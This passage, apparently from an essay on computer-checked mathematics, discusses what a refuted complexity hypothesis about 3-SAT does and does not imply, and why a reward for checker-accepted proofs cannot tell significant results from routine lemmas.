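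People also have to judge what a valid result is good for. This refutation matters to theorists because many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis or on a stronger version that is now also refuted. It doesn't necessarily let anyone solve large 3-SAT problems quickly. An algorithm that takes $2^{n/\log_2\log_2 n}$ steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about $2^{300}$ steps. The checker also doesn't measure how well a proof explains its result. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Unless people decided which statements were worth proving, a reward for accepted proofs would be the same for a routine lemma as for this refutation.
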